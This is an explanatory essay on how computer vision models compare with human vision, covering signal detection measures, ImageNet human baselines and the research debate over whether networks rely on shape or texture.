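# Human and machine vision: when a model sees differently, does it see worse?

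## What is the difference between seeing worse and seeing by other criteria?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that gets information out of images: it names the object in a photograph, counts the animals in a field, decides whether two pictures show the same face. Researchers compare its systems with human vision partly to learn how far anyone can trust them in place of a pair of eyes, and partly to learn whether they can serve as models of human perception. The earliest proposals, in the 1960s, were "clearly motivated by characteristics of human vision", as John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University, put it in Quanta Magazine's *Computers and Humans ‘See’ Differently. Does It Matter?*

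Today's systems learn their methods from data, and nobody specifies that these methods should resemble human ones. Such a system often gives the same answer as a person by using different features of the image. An accuracy score cannot show whether the system sees worse than the person or about as well by other means, largely for simple arithmetic reasons.

### How a model learns to name images

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for every category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is its answer. Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed result. Training starts with random weights. An algorithm repeatedly feeds in labelled photographs, measures how far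 the scores are from the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Training error measures only how well a network's answers match the labels. A network that recognizes cats by their outline and one that recognizes them by their fur do equally well in training if they get the same photographs right. A network therefore learns whatever cues predict the label, where a cue is any feature of an image from which an observer can infer the category. The mix of cues it learns depends on the photographs and the network's design.

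Researchers then score the network on images not used in training. The best-known test is the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe how a network named AlexNet won it in 2012. After training on 1.2 million images, AlexNet classified 50,000 new ones with a top-5 error rate of 16.4%, meaning that for 16.4% of the images the correct label was not among the five with the highest scores. The previous year's winner, which was not a deep network, had a top-5 error rate of 25.8%. By 2023 the best networks had top-5 error rates below 1%.

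AlexNet is a convolutional network. These networks slide small filters across the image, so a unit in the first layer responds to a patch only a few pixels wide. Later layers combine neighbouring responses, so their units draw on larger areas of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and updates each list at every layer using all the others, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer. A vision-language model learns from images together with text. Some of these models match pictures to captions. Others join an image network to a language model and answer questions about a picture in words, so their test results can also depend on how the questions are worded.

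### What "human level" refers to

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as a model. The famous ImageNet baseline, a top-5 error rate of 5.1%, came from one of two annotators described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500, and did slightly better than GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, which had an estimated error rate of 6.8% on the same images. The other annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258, and did much worse than GoogLeNet, with an error rate of about 12.0% against 5.8%.

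A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a 4.94% error rate, compared with 5.1% for the better-practised human annotator. As far as its authors knew, this was the first published result to beat the human figure. The paper cautions that a better score on this dataset does not make machine vision better at object recognition in general. Much of the human error had little to do with eyesight. Some of it came from fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 kinds of dog on the list, and some from annotators who did not realise that a category was on the list.

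*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more demanding human baseline than two trained annotators. The baseline would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, response format and tools as the model.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Even with a better baseline, accuracy itself would still have a problem that psychologists know well from experiments on people. Their standard tool for it is signal detection theory.

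Take a yes-or-no task: does this photograph contain an animal? The theory assumes that each photograph gives the observer, whether person or model, a certain amount of evidence for an animal, which a single number can express. Photographs with animals give more evidence on average than photographs without, but both kinds vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. A "yes" to a photograph with an animal is a hit, and a "yes" to a photograph without one is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F one can work out two quantities:

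d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.977) is about 2. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on language models, gives definitions that apply to any observer. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves in units of their spread. The quantity c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. An observer with a positive c needs a lot of evidence to answer "yes", and one with a negative c answers "yes" readily. Both measures assume the two curves are equally wide.

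Now compare two observers.

| Observer | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the photographs contain an animal | Accuracy if nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| B | 0.977 | 0.50 | about 2 | about −1 | about 74% | about 93% |

On the balanced set, B scores ten points lower than A because it raises a false alarm on half of the empty photographs. Yet B separates photographs with animals from those without exactly as well as A does, and raising its threshold by one standard deviation would make it perform identically to A. If most of the test photographs contained animals, B would score higher than A, though neither observer had changed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) raises the same problem for the inspection of damaged buildings, where a looser threshold can raise accuracy on a benchmark with many dangerous buildings even if discrimination stays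 the same or gets worse.

Sensitivity and bias can be measured separately in machines as well as in people. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 vision-language models pairs of wildlife photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same individual animal. A model that answers "yes" to every pair scores 50% on a balanced set, so they report sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) alongside accuracy. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses its own measures of bias and sensitivity for pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit. People and all eight vision models leaned towards "rabbit", but the models differed in how sharply they told the two animals apart.

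The criterion c describes where the threshold sits, whatever the cause. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, a study of people who judged which way a pattern moved, makes the point that a shift in c can start in the way the senses encode the stimulus. Perception can therefore affect c as well as d′, so a shift in c is not always just a habit of answering.

Psychologists call c the "criterion", which is easily confused with the wider sense of the word in this section's title. In that wider sense, an observer's perceptual criteria are the cues it relies on to decide what an image shows and the weight it gives each of them. Signal detection theory starts from a single number for the evidence in each image and does not specify which cues produced it. Two observers can therefore have the same d′ and c but rely on entirely different cues.

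### Two observers, two cues

Suppose the task is to sort photographs into cats and elephants, in equal numbers. The outline and the surface texture each indicate the right animal in 90% of the photographs. A misleading outline is equally common whether or not the texture is misleading. One observer uses only the outline and the other uses only the texture.

Both observers score 90%. If their errors fall evenly on cats and elephants, both also have a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0, so the measures in the previous section can't distinguish them, but their answers to individual photographs differ. They agree when both cues are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of photographs, and when both are wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. They disagree on the other 18%, where each is right half the time. An agreement of 82% is exactly what chance produces between two unrelated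 observers who are each right 90% of the time, so researchers measure error consistency, the agreement beyond that level.

If we then remove the texture, for instance by filling each outline with solid black, the texture-follower loses its only cue and drops to 50%, while the shape-follower stays at 90%. Scrambling the outline and keeping the surface reverses the results. A researcher who ran only one of these tests might conclude that the observer with the lower score can barely see. But each test measures how much an observer relies on one cue, not how well it does on ordinary photographs, where the two score the same.

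Whether an observer would do better by using both cues depends on what the cues are like. If each simply indicates "cat" or "elephant", an observer can only guess when they conflict, and no way of combining them gives more than 90% accuracy. Following one cue then does no harm on ordinary photographs, but it does a lot of harm when that cue is removed, because an observer who used both could fall back on the other. If the evidence comes in degrees, so that some outlines are plainly a cat's and others only vaguely so, an observer who added up both cues would reach a d′ of about 3.6 and an accuracy of about 96.5%, on the same bell-curve assumptions as before. Both single-cue observers would then be wasting information. So a difference in weighting can also be a loss of information, depending on the details of the task.

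The example is simplified but plausible. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) note in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that networks can reach high accuracy on ImageNet using either shape or texture features, so a good score doesn't show which a network uses.

### Decision rules and strategies

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, also distinguish a decision rule, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, from a strategy, which is the procedure that produces the mapping. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which are different algorithms but return the same ordered list every time, so they share a decision rule and differ in strategy. The shape-follower and the texture-follower have different decision rules, since they give different answers to 18% of the photographs. Similar errors are therefore necessary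 for a claim of similar strategy but do not prove it.

An experiment compares decision rules only on the images it contains, so two rules can give the same answers there and different answers on other images. Funke and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether a network could recognise closed contours. Each of their images contained a main line of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, with stray lines around it. People can trace such a line to see whether it closes, which psychologists think takes at least some global processing, across the whole figure. After training on these images, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 99.95% of new ones correctly. That score could easily be mistaken for proof that the network had learned what a closed figure is.

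The researchers then changed the drawings without retraining the network. It coped with extra segments, moderately sized curves and the absence of stray lines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black, about the same as their 88.39% on the original drawings.

The team also trained BagNet-33, a network that works only from patches of 33 × 33 pixels and so cannot follow a line across an image 256 pixels wide. It still scored close to 90%. The researchers had unintentionally left a clue in the patches. The stray lines all had fairly long segments, so a loose end on a short segment could only belong to an open main line. ResNet-50 probably did not depend on that clue, because it did well on a variant where new stray lines obscured the clue, while BagNet-33 failed. So there are probably at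 least two ways to score well on a test of closed contours, neither of which has been shown to be the way humans do it.

### Four readings of a disagreement

A person and a model may disagree about an image, or score differently on a set of images, for one or more of the following reasons.

- One of them extracts less information from the image.
- Both extract the same information and weight it differently.
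- The test put them under unequal conditions.
- The answer key, meaning the labels that decide which answers count as right, is open to dispute.

Rayeed and colleagues' benchmark contains a fairly clear case of too little information. One of its tasks is to measure a physical trait of a specimen from a photograph. Of the 18 models, 15 did no better than a rule that ignores the photograph and gives one fixed number every time. Whatever those models took from the image, it did not improve their answers. (The models were open-weight ones with at most 38.4 billion parameters, each with one attempt and no written-out reasoning, so the result does not extend to the largest systems.)

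The same benchmark also produced a different kind of failure. The hardest version of its same-animal task uses pairs in which appearance and identity conflict: different animals with the same pose, lighting, background and coat tone, and photographs of one animal that look as unlike each other as possible. Seventeen of the 18 models scored below chance. Random guessing scores 50% on such a set, and so does always answering "yes". To do reliably worse, a model has to use some information from the pictures, and the design of the pairs suggests that the models used overall appearance. A field biologist would go by the stripes or spots. The score doesn't show whether the models detected the markings but gave them too little weight, or could not make them out at all.

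Unequal conditions are harder to spot because they are in the method rather than the result. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* distinguishes what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show, and lists some of these inequalities. Human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, while a model may receive an image that is equally sharp throughout. A model often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer more freely. In their experiments, Wichmann and Geirhos show people each image for 200 milliseconds and then cover it with visual noise, to isolate fast recognition. The brief exposure suits that purpose but has no equivalent for a network.

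The human and machine percentages in the closed-contour study are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. People saw two images and picked the one with the closed line, whereas a classifier judges images one at a time. Choosing between two is easier. On the usual assumptions, a score of 88.39% on the two-image task corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7, and an unbiased observer with that sensitivity would get only about 80% of single images right.

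Rayeed and colleagues found that the records behind their questions listed some common names in Swedish, Danish or Norwegian. A model that gave the correct English name would have been marked wrong, so they translated the names before scoring. They also had to accept older scientific names, since *Felis concolor* and *Puma concolor* both refer to the cougar. ImageNet has had similar problems for years. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of the images it examined, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, are wrong, though this estimate rests partly on a single annotator's judgement. When a label is wrong, a model loses the point for naming the object correctly and gains it for repeating the mistake.

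## When shape and texture disagree, which do models follow, and is the other cue lost to them?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs). People nearly always named the shape, while the standard networks of the time mostly named the texture. This became one of the most studied differences between human and machine vision, and researchers still disagree about what the experiment measures.

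### The cue-conflict experiment

Convolutional networks are usually thought to assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But some networks could still name objects in pictures with a scrambled layout, and standard networks did badly on sketches, which suggested that they relied mostly on surface texture. Silhouettes and line drawings seemed to confirm this, since networks scored well below people on them. However, the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so unfamiliarity could have caused the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that kept more of the statistics of a photograph but whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

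They started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (knife, bottle, chair, oven, clock and keyboard). They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no texture in quite that sense, so they used pictures of many bottles crowded together. They replaced any picture that one of their four networks failed to name, because a network's response to conflicting cues means little if it could not recognise one of the source pictures.

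Style transfer then merged a picture of an object, such as a cat, with a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin. In this technique, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it resemble those to the two sources in different ways. The responses in a late layer, which record roughly what is where, must be close to those for the cat. The correlations between the network's filters must be close to those for the elephant skin. The algorithm sums these correlations over the whole image, which discards information about position. The finished image has the cat's contours and the elephant's wrinkles.

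The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture were from the same category.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. They saw each image for the usual 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them "There is no right or wrong answer", which is true of these images. The researchers gave the networks the same images and mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories onto the 16.

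The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that a ResNet-50 they trained chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5%. This calculation excludes the other 39.9% of its answers, which matched neither cue.

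In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another convolutional network of the period. A substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also ran the experiment with different instructions. Ten people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape and click on the texture category, still followed shape more often than texture. People evidently cannot switch between the two cues at will, at least not when they see an image for only a fifth of a second.

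### Shape bias in later models

The four networks in that experiment date from 2012 to 2015. Vision-language models give quite different results on the same images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asked many of them a multiple-choice question with the 16 categories as options, and separately asked for a short description of each image. The models' shape bias on the multiple-choice question ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Models that could do both tasks averaged 61.6% on the question and 63.9% in the descriptions. So they follow shape more often than texture, but much less consistently than people do.

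Most of the rise in shape bias from 22% to 60% seems to happen in the image encoder, not in the language model attached to it. Many of these vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions, and the common large version of CLIP already has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of 11 vision-language models with its own image encoder, the shape bias differed significantly in only four cases, and in two of those the full model had the lower shape bias. Learning from captions may still be part of the reason the encoder favors shape.

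The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the range describes systems several generations older than those on sale in late 2026. GPT-4V was an outlier that leaned towards texture, and it declined to answer 131 of the 1,280 questions. Gavrikov and colleagues knew of only one kind of model that reached the human level, a classifier built from an image generator.

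Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, ran the old images through three sizes of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP. Two of the three showed no significant preference for either cue. An ordinary ResNet-50 favored texture 77% of the time, much as it had in 2018. The claim that networks follow texture therefore still holds for convolutional networks with ordinary ImageNet training, but not for computer vision in general.

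### Is the losing cue undetected or only outweighed?

A network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin may have failed to detect the cat's shape, or may have detected it but given the skin texture more weight. Shape bias is calculated only from the network's final answers, so it can't distinguish between these cases, and researchers have had to use other measures.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every image in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur no longer indicates a lemur. They used a faster style transfer method than the one used to make the test images, so that the results would not depend on a single technique. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

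The accuracy figures help to explain why the ordinary network relied on texture. BagNet-9, a stricter version of BagNet-33, uses patches of only 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain an outline. On ordinary ImageNet, its five best guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of the images. When the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted pictures, the figure was 10.0%, while a full ResNet-50 trained and tested the same way reached 79.0%. Small surface details are therefore often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images, so training on them does little to make a network learn shape as well.

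Hermann and colleagues came to a similar view by training networks from scratch to sort conflict images by either shape or texture and comparing how quickly they learned each task. One set of images used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, an old device from psychology in which the two cues differ only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters with less data and in less time. The design of a convolutional network does not make shape especially hard to learn.

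A standard way to prepare training photographs is to cut a random piece out of each one, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A piece that small often shows an animal's fur but not its outline. When the same researchers cropped to the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger crops, distorted colours, blur, added noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, without any paintings.

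| ResNet-50 trained by Hermann and colleagues | Shape answers | Texture answers | Either cue | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 60.1% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| All changes combined | 38.3% | 23.3% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The new network recognised shapes more often and textures less often by about the same amount, so the share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed. At least on images whose shape and texture disagreed, it exchanged one cue for the other rather than simply becoming better at seeing. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points.

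Retraining changes the weights, though, so it shows what an architecture can learn but not what information the original network had encoded when it labeled the image "elephant".

To test whether the other cue is lost, Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and recorded their late layers' responses to images whose shape and texture disagreed. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the shape category from these responses and another to predict the texture category. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers reached 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. At the corresponding point in ResNet-50, they reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

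Two networks that mostly answered by texture thus still contained information about shape. This information became harder to read out in the layers after that point, which suggests that the last steps before the answer discard some of it. However, a trained classifier can pick up information that the network itself never uses. The classifier also may not have picked up the whole outline, since stretches of contour might be enough to tell a bicycle from a bear. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the idea that these networks are blind to shape.

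**Changing the question.** A vision-language model allows a more direct test, because one can ask the same model about the same image in another way. Gavrikov and colleagues asked some of their models to identify the shape in the image, or the texture. Requests for shape often changed little, probably because the models followed shape anyway. Requests for texture had more effect. The researchers also had a language model write one prompt after another, with feedback on the shape bias each prompt produced. By choice of prompt alone they could move the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% without much change in the share of answers that matched either cue. (The search ran on the test images themselves, so it proves that such prompts exist and says less about how they would do on new images.)

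This is good evidence that a model can still encode the cue it doesn't follow. The part of the model that encodes the image receives only the image, so its output doesn't depend on the question. If changing the question changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", that output must already have contained information about the elephant. The total share of answers matching either shape or texture also stayed about the same, so most of the changed answers switched to the other cue rather than to one of the remaining 14 categories.

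This would not be apparent from the model's confidence alone. In the three models whose confidence Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, nearly all of it went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the top two options in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model suppresses one.

Prompts shifted the models' preferences, but no model switched completely, and neither did people. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the instruction to ignore shape lowered people's preference for shape from 96% to about 70%, a shift similar in size to InternVL-Chat's. People can still see texture, such as an elephant's skin, so an incomplete shift doesn't show that the other cue is lost.

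### Winning a conflict and being needed

All of this concerns which cue an observer follows when two disagree. In ordinary photographs they seldom disagree, and the observer may not need the cue it follows when they do. It therefore helps to distinguish three things. *Preference* is which cue prevails when the cues conflict, and shape bias measures it. *Reliance* is how much accuracy an observer loses when a cue is suppressed. *Ability* is how well an observer can name the object from a cue when no other cue is available, or when asked to use that cue.

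Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, took over the title of the original paper and put a "not" in it. They have three complaints about the conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- Style transfer carries over more than texture. Colours and pieces of contour come along with it, so an answer that matches the "texture" category may rest on those.
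- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all over the image gets far more of the texture than of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons, and the icons were silhouettes. Anyone in doubt had a reason to match outlines.

One control experiment in the original study partly tests the second complaint. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to fit the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white. People still followed shape. The networks still had a texture bias, but it was weaker, as one would expect if the textured background had caused some of the effect. The researchers warn that these images are harder to interpret because shape and texture are less distinct in them.

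Burgert and colleagues then suppressed individual cues instead of setting them in conflict. They took 50 ImageNet photographs in each of the 16 categories and prepared five versions of each photograph. One was the original and one was in greyscale. A third was filtered to smooth away fine surface detail while largely preserving edges. The other two suppressed shape by cutting the photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disturbs the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names without icons. The table gives the share of its accuracy on the original photographs that each observer kept.

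| Observer | Accuracy on originals | Kept after 3 × 3 shuffle | Kept after 6 × 6 shuffle | Kept after smoothing | Kept in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a convolutional network) | 85.6% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
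| ViT (a vision transformer) | 92.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and almost three quarters after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that what the conflict experiment measured as reliance on texture may have been this dependence. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the fine shuffle. CLIP came closest to people after both shuffles and after smoothing.

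The figures also support a second reading, which the paper's title obscures. Removing texture lowered people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. The network therefore relies on texture much more than people do, though much less than it relies on local shape. Whether it counts as "texture-biased" depends on the comparison, and the original claim compared networks with people.

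People's performance also dropped less than the basic network's when shape was disrupted. By this measure, people rely less on shape than the network does, although they almost always follow shape when it conflicts with texture. Both results can hold because an observer with several usable cues can fall back on the others when one is disrupted.

Reliance also varies with the kind of picture. When Burgert and colleagues applied the same operations to networks trained on aerial and satellite images, texture mattered much more, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas that have no characteristic outline. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for a set of chest X-rays that had none. A ResNet-50 can therefore come to rely on any of these cues, depending on what it is trained to distinguish.

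### How much damage counts as equal?

One weakness of the comparison between texture and local shape is that shuffling the pieces of a photograph may do more damage than smoothing its surface. Burgert and colleagues checked each operation on 800 images with numerical measures of edges and fine detail. By those measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture information. A larger loss of accuracy would therefore be expected after the shuffle.

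The shuffle may also lower accuracy by creating sharp edges where the pieces meet. A 6 × 6 grid cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into pieces about 37 pixels wide. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, BagNet-33, which uses patches of 33 × 33 pixels, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time, so pieces of that size evidently contain plenty of information about the category. If ResNet-50 fails on them, either it depends on features that cross the cuts or the cuts themselves interfere with recognition. Burgert and colleagues list such side effects among the limitations of their method.

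Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to measure damage to shape and damage to texture on one scale. They point out that measures of edges can mislead. Moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its score for preserved shape but leaves the object just as easy to recognise. The relevant measure is how much an operation reduces the information about the object's category.

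Their scale works as follows. A fixed set of hand-designed filters turns every photograph into a long list of numbers. A statistical procedure then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the undamaged photographs. Separability, J, is the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread of the photographs within each category. The Semantic Degradation Index compares J before and after the damage:

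SDI = 1 − J(damaged) ÷ J(undamaged)

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before, and an SDI of 0.5 means they have lost half their separability. The researchers blurred the photographs to suppress texture and warped them on a flexible grid to suppress shape, each at many strengths, then compared accuracy where the blur and the warp had similar SDIs. All five convolutional networks in the study lost more of their accuracy after blurring than after warping. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

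I would be wrong to treat this as the last word, however, and so would anyone else.

The study changed the operations as well as the scale, so the reversal may be due as much to the switch from shuffling to warping as to the calibration. Blur also harms shape, cutting one of the two measures of shape to 57% of its original value in a check at one representative setting. Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to the same 800 photographs on which they measured separability, with up to 512 dimensions available, so part of J may reflect chance features of those photographs that any alteration would disturb. Three other measures of distance between categories gave broadly similar trends.

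It is therefore still unclear whether older convolutional networks need texture more than local shape, and the answer may always depend on how researchers remove each cue. The difference between older and newer models is better supported, since in both studies the vision transformers generally held up better than the ordinary convolutional networks, whichever cue the researchers suppressed.

### Could people recognise the textures?

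Kim and colleagues tested whether both cues were visible in the conflict images. They had 88 people name the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. (Error consistency, also written κ, is a different measure.) Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

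That low figure matters for interpreting the original result in humans. If people often can't tell what a texture belongs to, they will rarely choose its category, and their shape bias will be high whichever cue they prefer. This may also partly explain why people had difficulty when told to follow texture.

Shape bias also doesn't show how often a model's answers match either cue. A model whose answers match the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one with 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could use all their labels, their answers matched the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The other three quarters matched neither. Restricting the networks to the test's categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%, but it also changed some of their answers. For example,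 a network that ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second is counted as answering "cat" if "rabbit" isn't one of the categories.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories, and each image presents one cue with as little as possible of the other. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. Agreement among the raters rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.79 for texture. A model's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all its labels, so a correct label in second place scores a half. The model's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. (This "sensitivity" is not the d′ of signal detection theory.) Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of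 the two sensitivities.

On this measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. All three OpenCLIP models, which showed little preference before, lean significantly towards shape.

The drop from 0.77 to 0.49 does not refute the original finding, because the two numbers measure different things. Shape and texture do not compete in the new images, so 0.49 means that ResNet-50 does about equally well with a clock's shape and a strawberry's surface. It does not show which cue the model would follow if one image combined them. The two halves of the test also use different categories, so the comparison depends on how well the chosen shapes and textures match in difficulty. As further support, Kim and colleagues report that networks whose training should encourage shape preference show more of it on their benchmark. This is some support, but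 it assumes that the training had the expected effect, which is partly what such a benchmark is meant to test.

### Preference, reliance and ability

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict images with a neutral question | Preference | How well the observer could use the losing cue |
| Conflict images with a request for one cue | Ability to use that cue against competition | Whether a failure lies in the vision or in following the request |
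| Suppression of one cue | Reliance | How much of the loss comes from the strength or side effects of the operation |
| Suppression at matched damage | Reliance, on a common scale | Whether the scale captures the information that the model uses |
| Images with one cue only, as in REFINED-BIAS | Ability | Which cue wins when both are present |
| A classifier trained on hidden layers | Whether the information is present in the network | Whether the network's answers depend on it |
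| Retraining on altered images | What the design can learn | What the original network had registered |

Recent work has begun to test the same network with more than one of these methods. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so pick up edges better than surfaces. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, in part to imitate the answers of a network trained on event-camera data. On the conflict images, its preference shifted strongly towards shape. It also lost accuracy faster than a normally trained ResNet-34 when photographs were cut into a grid and the pieces shuffled, so it relied more on intact shape. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe the conflict result as a shift in preference towards shape and do not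 claim it shows that the network has stopped relying on texture.

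## When only the overall shape is left, do models still recognise the object?

To test whether a model that usually answers from local detail can name an object by its overall shape alone, researchers remove the detail or make it useless, then ask for the object's name. If the picture contains no rival cue, a preference for another cue can't explain a wrong answer. Conflict images show only which cue an observer follows, and suppressing a cue shows only how much accuracy depends on it.

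In this research, "overall shape" can mean an object's outer contour, which is all that a silhouette preserves. It can also mean configuration, the arrangement of the object's parts, such as an elephant's trunk at the front and its tail at the back. Some tests measure contour and others measure configuration, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Why high scores never required it

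BagNets, which came up in the closed-contour study, are the clearest evidence that a good ImageNet score doesn't require either. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them as variants of ResNet-50 whose decisions would be easier to explain. A BagNet collects evidence for each category from many small image patches and combines it regardless of where the patches lie.

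With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224 × 224 image, BagNets' five best guesses included the correct label 87.6% of the time. Patches of 17 × 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. When only the first guess counted, BagNets scored 61.3% with 33-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 41.4% with 9-pixel patches. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score 0.1%.

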